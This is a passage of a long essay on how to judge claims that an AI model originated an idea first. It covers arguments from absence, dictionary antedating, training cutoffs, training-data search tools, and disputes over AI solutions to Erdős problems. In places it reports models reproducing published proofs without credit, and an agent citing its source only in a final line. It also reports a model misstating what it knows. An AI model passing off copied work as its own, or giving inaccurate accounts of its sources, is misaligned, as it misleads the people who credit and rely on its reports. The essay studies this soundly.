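An empty search can even make a single earlier telling more likely. Suppose a historian starts with a 50% chance that nobody had told the story before the chatbot, a 30% chance that one person had told it once, and a 20% chance that there had been fifty tellings. After the search finds nothing, the chance of fifty tellings falls to 2%, the chance of none rises to 62%, and the chance of one rises to 36%. One public telling is enough to make a person first, so it matters as much to precedence as fifty would.

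The formula assumes that traces are lost independently, but often losing one makes it more likely that the others are lost too. If all fifty tellings were on one closed forum, a crawler that could not enter it would miss every one. If there is a 40% chance that something like this hides all the tellings, the chance of finding at least one is 0.6 × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*), which cannot exceed 60% however many there were. With fifty tellings, the chance of finding one falls from 92% to 55%, and the chance that they exist despite an empty search rises from 7% to 31%.

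Language can have the same effect. If the story passed among Dutch sailors, an English search would miss all their letters. For many years, archaeologists found no sites older than 13,500 years in the places they had explored, which supported the view that people reached the Americas no earlier than that. Wallach notes that discoveries elsewhere have strongly challenged that view.

Among the common kinds of missing source, speech is the largest. *Shakespeare, Word-Coining and the OED* (Charlotte Brewer, 2012) discusses words whose oldest known use is in Shakespeare. One is the oath "'sBlood" (by God's blood), for which the dictionary's first three examples all come from his plays. Shakespeare surely wasn't the first person to swear that way, but earlier speakers left no text to search. Similarly, Velmouth's dockers may have told the clock story in the pub for a century. Strictly, that would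 count as circulation, because other people could hear the story, but no archive would contain it.

### An undated post

Leaving undated sources out of the comparison favours the AI, because log entries have times and many forum posts do not. In the clock story, the only known rival to the chatbot's answer is an undated forum post.

Suppose instead that the forum opened in January 2019 and no archive saved the thread until August 2024. The author could have written the post at any time in those 67 months, 58 of which came before the chatbot's answer in November 2023. If every month is equally likely, the chance that the post is older than the answer is 58/67, or about 87%.

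This figure comes entirely from the age of the forum and the date of the capture. In the original version of the case, the forum opened in about 2009 and an archive saved the thread in February 2024. The same reasoning would then give a 98% probability that the post is older, although the post itself contains no more evidence of its age. The result for the newer forum also depends heavily on the assumption.

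| Assumption about the post | Chance that it is older than the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Every month from January 2019 to August 2024 is equally likely | 87% |
| Members wrote about the fire three times as often from November 2023 | 68% |
| Archives take 24 months on average to save a new thread | 67% |
| There is an even chance that the author got the story from that answer | 43% |
| A complete list of threads from June 2023 does not include this one | 36% |
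| Archives take six months on average to save a new thread | 22% |

In the second row, each of the last nine months counts three times, which gives 58/85. The archive rows are based on the assumption that a crawler is equally likely to save the thread in any month. If the average delay is *m* months, the chance that a thread waited more than nine months is roughly *e*^(−9/*m*), with a small correction because the forum is only 67 months old. Threads on a forum that crawlers visit often therefore tend to be young when they are first captured. The June list row leaves a window of fourteen months, only five of which come before the answer.

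The fourth row requires judging from the text whether the author took the story from the chatbot's answer. If she did, her post must be later. If she didn't, the calculation in the first row applies, so the result is half of 87%. GDELT Project's *Do LLM's Truly "Create" Or Merely "Arrange"* likewise raises the possibility that web pages sharing long passages with ChatGPT's output were made with ChatGPT. A close match between the post and the answer would suggest that one was copied from the other, but wouldn't show which came first.

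These percentages, which are not measurements, show that an undated post can't settle the question without further evidence, such as the forum's post numbers or its owner's database.

### First dates in dictionaries

Lexicographers have far more experience with claims to be first. The *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) aims to give the oldest known written use of each word, and its editors have been revising the 1989 edition since 2000. In *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary*, Williams (2023) compared the first dates in about 96,000 revised entries with those in the 1989 edition.

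In the early 2000s, the editors moved the first date earlier in 38–44% of the entries they revised. From 2013, the share was 62–66%. Williams attributes most of the increase to large searchable collections of old text, such as Google Books and newspaper databases, and to better ways of searching them. In some entries revised before 2007, the editors had left the first date unchanged because they looked for an older use and found none. Williams estimates that just under half of those entries might now have an older first date.

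These figures don't transfer directly to AI claims. The dictionary's original readers worked on paper more than a century ago, so a modern search starts from a better position. But a computer can find a word by its spelling, while someone retelling the clock story may share no distinctive word with the chatbot. The size of the changes matters too. In the early 2000s, more than four-fifths of the earlier dates were less than fifty years older than the ones they replaced. Jürgen Schäfer, who had predicted a similar pattern, considered changes of that size fairly trivial for the history of a language. The chatbot's lead over the magazine, however, is sixteen months, and a change of two years would reverse it.

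In 12–15% of entries the first date moved later, for instance because scholars redated a manuscript or the editors decided that a quotation did not illustrate the word. So *H* ≤ *h* holds only if *h* has the right date and contains the right idea.

The Oxford English Dictionary credited Shakespeare with too many first uses, partly because its original editors searched his work more thoroughly than other writers'. They recorded almost every word he used and quoted him about 33,000 times, more than twice as often as anyone else. A new word in wide use around 1600 was therefore likely to enter the dictionary under his name. Charlotte Brewer compared the old and revised entries from *M* to *rotness* and found that the number of words first attributed to Shakespeare fell from 406 to 263. The revisers found "newsmonger" a few years earlier in Thomas Nashe, and moved "ratcatcher" from 1592 to 1565.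 Some of the losses came from a change in how the editors date his plays, and he still has more first uses than any other writer since the Middle Ages.

A chatbot with a searchable log has the same advantage over forum posts and local newspapers that Shakespeare has over his lesser-known contemporaries. Its answers are preserved with timestamps, while most records of people who may have said the same things are missing.

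If other people use a word soon after its first known use, it may already have been in circulation. The linguist David Crystal found about 640 words that other writers used within 25 years of Shakespeare's first known use, and suggested that perhaps half of them were already entering the language. Likewise, if two people with no link to the chatbot had told the clock story within a month of its answer, it would be reasonable to suspect an older source. Charlotte Brewer objects to Crystal's method because the OED's editors chose quotations unevenly, so a word may have been in use even when the dictionary has no quotation for it. Archives are also incomplete, so an idea missing from them may still have been circulating.

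### Estimating a start from scattered sightings

Statisticians can estimate when something first occurred from the occurrences they have, even if they haven't found the first one. Conservation scientists use the last sightings of a rare animal to estimate when it died out. Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021) reversed one such method in *Dating first cases of COVID-19* to estimate when the pandemic began.

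The method uses the five to ten earliest days with reported cases in each country. It estimates the date of the first case as a weighted sum of those dates, θ = Σ*a*ᵢ*T*ᵢ, where the weights *a*ᵢ depend on how the dates *T*ᵢ are spaced. It also gives a date before which the true start is unlikely to lie. For China, the estimated date of the first case was 17 November 2019, with a 95% limit of 4 October, while the official account placed the start in early December.

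The method was less accurate for France. It put the first French case at 19 January 2020, with an early limit of 4 January. But doctors who reviewed old hospital records had already identified a patient from 27 December, eight days before that limit. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of testing and reporting affects the results. A method that uses only reported cases can't measure how many early ones doctors missed.

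A simpler calculation shows why this approach would be risky for the clock story. Suppose a search in January 2026 finds five human tellings, the oldest of which is the magazine's from ten months earlier. If people have told the story at a steady rate since it began *T* months ago, the chance that all five tellings fall in the last ten months is (10/*T*)⁵. This chance drops to 5% when *T* is about 18, so the story would probably have begun no earlier than July 2024, well after the chatbot's answer. With only two tellings, the same limit would be in the spring of 2022, well before the chatbot's answer.

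The steady rate is a poor assumption, so the five tellings support the chatbot's claim less than they appear to. One person might know a story for years before a magazine prints it and dozens of readers repeat it. Those readers would all be copying the magazine, so their tellings would not be separate evidence of when the story began. In *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024) avoid assuming a steady rate by modelling how an infection spreads and estimating the delay between the first infection and a given number of reported cases. Their method is hard to apply here because nobody knows how fast an explanation of a Victorian fire spreads.

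Roberts and colleagues also removed cases much earlier than the rest, because a traveller may have brought the virus to a country without starting the main outbreak there. In Italy, removing one such case moved the estimated start from 1 January to 20 February. Removing such cases is sensible for an epidemic and might suit a study of influence, but it would be wrong for establishing precedence, because an 1871 pamphlet that nobody read would still have been public before the chatbot existed.

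### Who has to prove it

If neither side can prove its case, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. A sceptic can argue that whoever claims an AI was first should prove it, particularly since the provider controls the log and may benefit from the claim. The claimant can reply that nobody can prove there is no older source, whereas a sceptic needs to find only one to refute the claim. If the mere possibility of an older source were enough to defeat a claim, nobody could claim to be first with anything, and people accept human claims to priority on the same kind of evidence.

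The comparison with human claims is partly valid, but a language model learns by predicting what people have written. This is a reason to start with a higher *p* for its ideas than for those of a person who has worked on a problem for years. In mathematics, people have announced AI results as new and then found them in older papers.

Legal rules depend on what is in dispute. Sterne Kessler's *When AI is the inventor the patent problem starts before filing* notes that someone who challenges the named inventor in a US district court needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a high standard. But that challenge concerns a patent that an examiner has already considered, whereas nobody has examined a company's claim about its chatbot. According to Thomson Reuters' *Patent Law and Generative AI 101* (2024), once an examiner produces an older publication, the law presumes that it tells a skilled reader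 enough to make the invention, and the applicant has to show that it doesn't. In copyright cases, even a sincere denial may fail. Riehl, a technology lawyer, described a judge who believes a musician who says she did not knowingly copy a song, but rules that she copied it subconsciously.

Wallach observes that in archaeology, anyone who rejects an argument from absence usually has to give a specific reason. When excavators failed to find the walls of Jericho, some people suggested that later events had removed every trace, but most scholars thought this was an excuse. The practice makes sense because a good excavation has a high *d*.

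For ideas, the burden of proof should shift as the search improves. Before any search, it falls on the person who claims the AI was first. After a thorough search with a tested *d*, "there could be an older source" is a weak objection, and a sceptic should say where the search could have missed one, such as in a closed forum or a Dutch sailor's letters. If someone then finds an older, dated human version, the claimant has to explain why it doesn't count.

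Matt Brewer defends making arguments from absence even when *d* is low, because they give other people a reason to look. The geologist Robert Stern argued that plate tectonics began less than a billion years ago, partly because older rocks lack certain minerals and formations. His critics replied that erosion might have destroyed that evidence, and the disagreement led to useful research on how such rocks form and survive. Similarly, announcing that nobody has found an older telling of the clock story might prompt a retired pilot to search her attic. This is a good reason to publish the claim as a hypothesis, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

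A properly qualified claim gives the result of the search and enough detail for others to judge it. For Velmouth, it might read:

> The oldest dated version of the clock story we have found is a chatbot's answer from 14 November 2023. In September 2026 we searched English-language pages in Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, and two newspaper archives, for any account in which the two shifts went by different clocks. In a trial, the same search found 13 of 20 comparable stories. We could not search closed forums, private letters or Dutch sources. One forum post is undated and may be older.

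## Whether the model had already met the idea

If nobody had told the clock story in public before 14 November 2023, the chatbot was first, but it may not have thought of the story itself. Premise 4 is that the idea did not come from the training data, the prompt or a search. Each of these sources would show up in a different record.

| Route | Record that would reveal it | Who usually holds it |
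|---|---|---|
| Training data | All the text the model trained on, in every round of training | The developer |
| The prompt or earlier chats | The whole conversation, plus anything the system carried over from other chats | The provider, and sometimes the user |
| A web search | The search terms, and the text of every page the system opened | The provider |

### The prompt and the web search

The transcript of one chat may not show everything the model received. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel points out that many chatbots keep summaries of earlier conversations and use them in later ones. The Velmouth user might have mentioned in October that the harbour's two clocks disagreed. If the system added a summary of that chat to his plain question in November, the answer would look like the model's own idea to anyone who read only the November transcript.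 Mossel therefore wants researchers to publish the context for every chat that contributed to a discovery.

A user can also supply part of an idea. A user who asks "Could the clocks have had something to do with it?" gives away less than the full story but much more than one who asks "Why did the fire spread?" A reader can use the fixed description of the idea to mark which of its essential parts the user had already stated.

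Systems that search the web raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that run many searches before answering. They used six sets of medical exam questions, some of which people have been copying onto revision sites and forums for years. For about a quarter of the questions in one set, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened a page that gave away the answer. It then answered correctly more than 95% of the time, and it often abandoned its earlier line of reasoning. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set.

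Wang and colleagues did most of their work on Tongyi because it shows every query, page and intermediate step. These records show that the agent had retrieved the answer, but not that it needed to. With web search switched off, the same agent still answered 72% of the first set correctly. If the Velmouth chatbot had opened the forum thread before replying, nobody could credit it with the clock story based on that reply, even though it might have produced the story without the thread.

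### What a training cutoff rules out

If the prompt was clean and the system ran no search, any human source must have reached the model through its training, so a text first written after the training cutoff can't be the source. The table shows what would follow from three possible dates for the forum post if the cutoff was the end of April 2023.

| When the forum member wrote her post | Was she before the chatbot? | Could the model have trained on her post? |
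|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| December 2023 | No | No |

If she wrote the story in August, the chatbot wasn't first, but it may still have come up with the story itself, because it can't have learned it from her. But the training cutoff rules out only her post as a source. She and the model could both have got the story from the watchman's pamphlet of 1871.

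The cutoff date has to be the one for the model version that produced the output. Mossel notes that companies keep updating their commercial models, so one product name can cover versions with different cutoffs. Post-training can also add text newer than the pre-training data. Providers may also train later models on their users' conversations, which would include one user's private theory in the training data.

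Even the stated cutoff dates can be uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) gives OpenAI's stated cutoff for its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as July 2024, while *Re-Search* (2026) gives it as June. *Re-Search* also reports that DeepSeek's public summary dates the collection of some training data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to no later than about May 2025, whereas an outside audit estimated an effective cutoff of July. If someone first posted an idea in June 2025, the model could have read it in training if the July estimate is right, but not if data collection ended in May.

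### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Outsiders can check a model's stated cutoff by asking it about dated events. Pęzik and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions with hard-to-guess answers about news from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, ordered the scores by date, and used a statistical method to find sudden drops.

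Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of the main training, with later rounds adding less text. But their results show a drop in February 2023 for at least ten other models, from eight companies. It seems unlikely that so many companies stopped collecting text in the same month, so the cause may be the questions or the web itself.

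GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell in September 2023, about ten months before its stated cutoff, but this doesn't show that it trained on nothing newer. A correct answer about an unpredictable event is good evidence that the training data extends at least to that event, but a wrong answer may only mean that the data contained too little about it. The latest events a model can reliably answer questions about therefore give only the earliest possible date for its newest training text. Ruling out a source requires a date after which no training text could have been added. For a model that anyone can download, the release date is such a limit, because later training can't change copies that people already have.

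*m* can be much earlier than *C* for several reasons. People keep writing about an event for years, so at any cutoff the most recent events have had the least coverage. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on text up to 1840. The model's familiarity with events starts to fall before that year. The court chronicles that make up most of its later material stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856.

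Modern web crawls also contain a lot of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which versions each model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models predicted versions from 2019 best. New crawls had collected many old copies, and deduplication programs had missed those with small differences. FalconRW's training data excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still predicted versions from a particular date best because other sites had copied the articles. So even if a developer had excluded the Velmouth forum, the clock story could have reached the model through a copy of the thread.

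A model's apparent cutoff also depends on the questions it is asked. Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's scores on news questions dropped in February and September 2023. In the financial tests of *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the same model did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021. Because accuracy can fall gradually over many months, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates both the month when the decline starts and the month when it levels off, using 200 new financial questions for each month since January 2023.

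Asking the model what it knows is a poor substitute for these tests. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 answered 76% of the test facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. Among facts from the period it had knowledge of, it correctly answered 75% of those it said it didn't know. A chatbot's denial that it has come across the clock story is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Searching the training text

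A more direct check is to search the training text, if the developer has released it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool, *OLMoTrace*, that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. It covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

The tool is fast because it uses an index called infini-gram, which sorts every position in the collection by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. This puts every occurrence of "railway clock" together, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, and 43 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries.

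OLMoTrace finds the longest strings of whole words in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A match can't run past the end of a sentence. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing an answer of average length (458 tokens) took about 4.5 seconds.

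Most commercial developers don't release their training data, but outsiders can search the public web text they often use. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three monthly Common Crawl releases from early 2025. That is about 5% of the size of the full Common Crawl, which they estimate one large computer could index in 1,200 days, or 1,500 of them in 19 hours. Their index is less than half the size of the text, and counting how often a short phrase appears takes under half a second.

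They used it to look for published test questions. The program cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and labels the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occur in the collection. This works when websites have copied a question exactly. But if the chatbot had written "the outgoing watchmen left by the railway clock", the program would miss a pamphlet that said "the men going off duty kept railway time", because the two share no 50-character string. It could also miss a Dutch version, which might share only the name of the town.

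Even small changes can defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranked first. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point ranking measure.

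OLMoTrace can also suggest a match that doesn't exist. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that the tool merges overlapping matches. If one document contains "the watchmen went home at midnight" and another contains "at midnight by the railway clock", it may highlight the combined sentence even though no document contains it. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating even a genuine match as the cause of an answer.

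For the clock story, it would be better to search for the rare word "Velmouth" and read every document that contains it. If the model's full training data were open, this search would cover everything the model had trained on. Finding 300 such documents, none of which mentioned the clocks, would therefore be much stronger evidence than an empty web search. The search could miss the story only in a text that misspelled the town's name or left it out.

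### Models trained only on old text

Another test of origination is whether a model can reach an idea that nobody had published by the date its training text ends. Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is not enough. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B such an instruction. It succeeded on 68% of factual questions, but on only 39% of questions about the indirect effects of later events when the test required the right answer for the earlier date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asking GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share of outcomes it reported already knowing from 39% to 1%, but hardly changed its accuracy. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) recommends using models whose training text actually ends at the chosen date.

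Several research groups have trained language models on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one trained on English text from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of pre-1918 Polish and surveys other models, including Ranke-4B.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters (adjustable weights) | Tokens of training text |
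|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |

Levine and colleagues propose testing whether talkie can arrive at later inventions, such as the xerographic copying that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. Carlson had the idea more than eighty years earlier, so the experiment would test only whether talkie can originate it independently. Even if talkie succeeded, it might have drawn on a forgotten pamphlet from the 1920s that described the same process.

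The results so far are modest. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of programs in Python, which was created decades later, and asked them to write new ones. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. The training text can't have contained that program, but the prompt supplied nearly all of it.

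Each model in this test had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one program was correct. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt would pass 63% of the time. One success in a hundred can still be an original idea, but it has to be recognised. A computer can check a Python program by running it, but if the idea were a new copying process, the person who picked out the right answer would deserve part of the credit.

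The main difficulty is keeping later text out of the training data. Levine and colleagues call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction", but they report that their model, talkie, can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could give details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. Later text can get in through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book.

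Modern programs for reading scanned pages make fewer mistakes than older ones, but Levine and colleagues found that the modern programs sometimes insert modern facts into the text. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on the older programs' output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of that output raised this to about 70%.

Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues took their first examples of good answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this shapes its behaviour. Luo and colleagues instead restricted TypewriterLM's practice answers to words from the historical sources. That rule would exclude the word "photocopier", but not a description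 of a photocopier in words from 1912.

A few years' difference in training data can matter, as it does for GPT-1900, a smaller model for physics. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version includes some text from after 1900, so there is a separate, stricter one. Another version was trained further on physics texts from before 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck introduced the energy quantum in December 1900, so those texts could have described it, and testing whether that version could reach quantum theory unaided would prove little.

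Outsiders can't search talkie's training text for such leaks. When Willison (2026) wrote about the model in April, anyone could download it, but its makers had not released the training text.

Even a perfectly clean model might be too weak for its failure to be much evidence. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to each possible answer, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. If talkie fails to invent xerography, a larger model might still succeed.

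### Mossel's case for disclosure

Mossel argues that claims of AI reasoning are not yet scientific, because nobody could refute them. To refute a claim that a model reasoned its way to a new result, a critic would have to show that the result was already in the model's training data or that the user supplied it. Developers keep the training data closed, and researchers usually don't publish their transcripts. Updates can also make it impossible to repeat the experiment with the same model. If researchers report only their successes, nobody can tell how many earlier attempts failed.

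He is also wary of the model's own searches. When a user asks whether a result is new, the model typically replies that it couldn't find the result anywhere, and the user then announces it as new. But nobody has measured how likely such a search is to find an older source if one existed.

His proposal is that anyone who attributes a discovery to an AI should make four things public:

- the training algorithm, meaning the exact code that trained the model
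- the training data, in a form that people can search
- the model itself, including its weights
- the full transcript of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

Mossel thinks the training data matter most and the transcript is easiest to provide. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the general secrecy about training data. The OLMo models also have open training data.

The argument is sound for origination but not for precedence. A critic who produces the 1871 pamphlet has shown that the chatbot was not first, but without the training data she may never be able to show that the model took the story from it. Training cutoffs help a little, since they sometimes rule out a suspected source. Disclosing the training data wouldn't entirely solve the problem because, as Mossel himself observes, a result may be in the data in other words or another language, where a search could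 easily miss it.

One objection is that a model can make something new out of familiar parts. When OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation word for word in the training data. That step, which works out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, does not solve the problem by itself. Similarly, a model trained on both the railway notice and the harbour rule book would still have originated the clock story if it put them together itself. Mossel, however, counts uncredited recombination as part of the problem, and imagines an agent that merges recent conference papers into a new one without naming them. Both positions can be right, because a new combination may still need to cite its sources.

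A second objection is that nobody asks human discoverers to list everything they have read. A mathematician who publishes a proof cites the works she knows she used, and her colleagues accept that she may have forgotten others. Mossel, too, allows that nobody needs to credit common knowledge. But someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in seventy years, and OLMo's training data would fill more than a thousand such lifetimes. A given obscure text is therefore much more likely to be in a model's training data than among the things a particular person has read. A person can also usually say where she got an idea, though her memory may fail her. In disputes over AI proofs, people have called the machine version of this memory failure "subconscious plagiarism".

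A fair standard would therefore require more than a list of citations, but it need not require every company to publish all its data. To test one claim, an independent examiner could search the developer's training data for that idea, as with the output log, and publish the search terms and any matches. The claimant could release the transcript, any saved context and the pages the system opened with very little effort.

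## Published sources found late: the Erdős problems

The Velmouth fire is invented, but mathematicians have had real disputes of the same kind, many over problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered money for answers to some of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives the site's totals in August 2026 as 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

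The collection is a good test of premise 3, that no person had circulated the idea before the AI's output. Each problem has a fixed statement. Experts can check a proposed proof, and a computer can check one written in a formal language such as Lean. Since August 2025 visitors have been able to comment on each problem, so people who know the older literature or enjoy searching it soon see an announced solution.

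Earlier solutions are still hard to find by searching. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) points out that Bloom's problem numbers go back only to early 2024, so a search for "Erdős problem 397" won't find an older solution. The person who wrote that solution may have used different terms, and may not have known that Erdős had asked the question.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

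In autumn 2025, mathematicians tried using OpenAI's GPT-5 for this kind of search. They gave it a link to or a screenshot of each problem that the site listed as open, and told it to look online for a solution anyway. In one case GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot alone.

The mathematician Mark Sellke announced in October that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (eWeek). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them, and "open" on the site meant only that Bloom personally didn't know of one. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously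 difficult math problems?*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

Sellke had described how a website listed the problems, and Weil turned that into a claim about mathematics. An "open" label means that someone, often one person working alone, looked for a solution and found none, and readers can't tell how thorough the search was. Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and people had solved some of those years earlier. Nobody should have read the label as evidence that no solution existed, though the episode showed that GPT-5 was good at finding old papers.

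### Google DeepMind's study

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, to try to solve the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. The team published its failures along with its successes in January 2026, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Aletheia's own checks marked 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists examined closely. The team could not clearly mark 12 of the 212 answers right or wrong, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. It graded the other 200 as follows.

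| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row fail premise 2 because they don't state the same idea that a solution to Erdős's problem would. Some problem statements, on the website or in Erdős's own papers, were missing a condition, which made the problems too easy. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term because it hadn't been given the definitions Bloom's site uses.

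The team sorted the remaining 13 into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first correct solution, as far as the team could tell | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Aletheia found the first known answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia produced a solution, and people then found an older one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
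| Literature identification | Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The team claims precedence only for the autonomous and partial solutions. It gives up precedence for the rediscoveries, though in its view Aletheia apparently worked out those solutions itself.

The team at one stage counted nine new solutions. More searching and advice from outside experts reduced the count to five in the first public version of the paper, and a reader's observation reduced it to four in the version of 5 February 2026. Five of the nine claims therefore failed on premise 3 because of earlier work in the literature, although their proofs were sound. Feng and colleagues say that the longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. A formal proof in Lean would not have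 helped, because Lean checks only that a proof is correct and does not search for earlier publications.

They call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", because further searching can only remove solutions from the list of new ones. They find it plausible that people had already discovered all of the remaining solutions but thought them too minor to publish. An unpublished solution would not affect precedence, but a published theorem that includes the answer as a special case might.

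### Twelve days too late

Wouter van Doorn, the reader who reduced the count to four, noticed that the part of problem 935 that Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in problem 367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, before Aletheia's run began on 2 December.

His comment came first, since it was public twelve days before the run, but Aletheia probably didn't get the solution from it. The team searched the agent's logs and confirmed that the agent had not opened the page, and the comment was posted after the underlying model's training cutoff. If DeepMind's logs and cutoff date are right, the comment is a real version of the Velmouth forum post from August 2023, which came before the chatbot's answer but too late for the model to have trained on it.

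Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and about as hard as an exercise for graduate students, so van Doorn and Aletheia could both have put it together from the same textbook facts.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

The team made similar checks on the other rediscoveries. As Aletheia works, it writes a trace of its reasoning that also shows which sources it consults. For problem 659, the team confirmed from the trace that the agent had not opened a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, which gives essentially the same result but omits one case needed for a full solution.

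A trace can show that a system looked something up, but not that its model learned it in training. Problem 1089 is to find how many points in *d*-dimensional space guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. Bannai and Bannai had answered it in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia never opens that paper in its trace, but it repeatedly mentions the 1983 sequel, whose publication details are almost the same, and its solution relies on a theorem from the sequel. Under the team's own rule this is an independent rediscovery, but the team thinks it is very likely "subconscious plagiarism", its term for when an AI reproduces knowledge from its training without credit.

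The check is therefore too weak to support the label "independent rediscovery". DeepMind is better placed than anyone to search the training data, but the paper reports a search of only the traces and acknowledges that this search could not detect leakage from training.

Aletheia's answer to Problem 333 went through a proof from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman, but cited the paper only in its last line. Without that line, a reader could have taken the proof for Aletheia's own.

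Other people did announce a solution to 333 as new. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro. He described 333 as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself and no person had solved before. Within hours another user pointed to the 1977 paper, in which Erdős had published the answer before he published the question. DeepMind's team could correct the claim quickly because Aletheia had found the paper earlier that month. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had "fallen for this twice now", and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

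*Beyond Correctness* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models reuse proofs without credit. In a later test that used unpublished research problems, human judges found several cases where a model had solved a problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result line by line, keeping its terminology and notation but not citing it. The notation revealed the copying, which would be harder to detect if a model reworded the proof more thoroughly.

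### Problem 397 and the Chinese test

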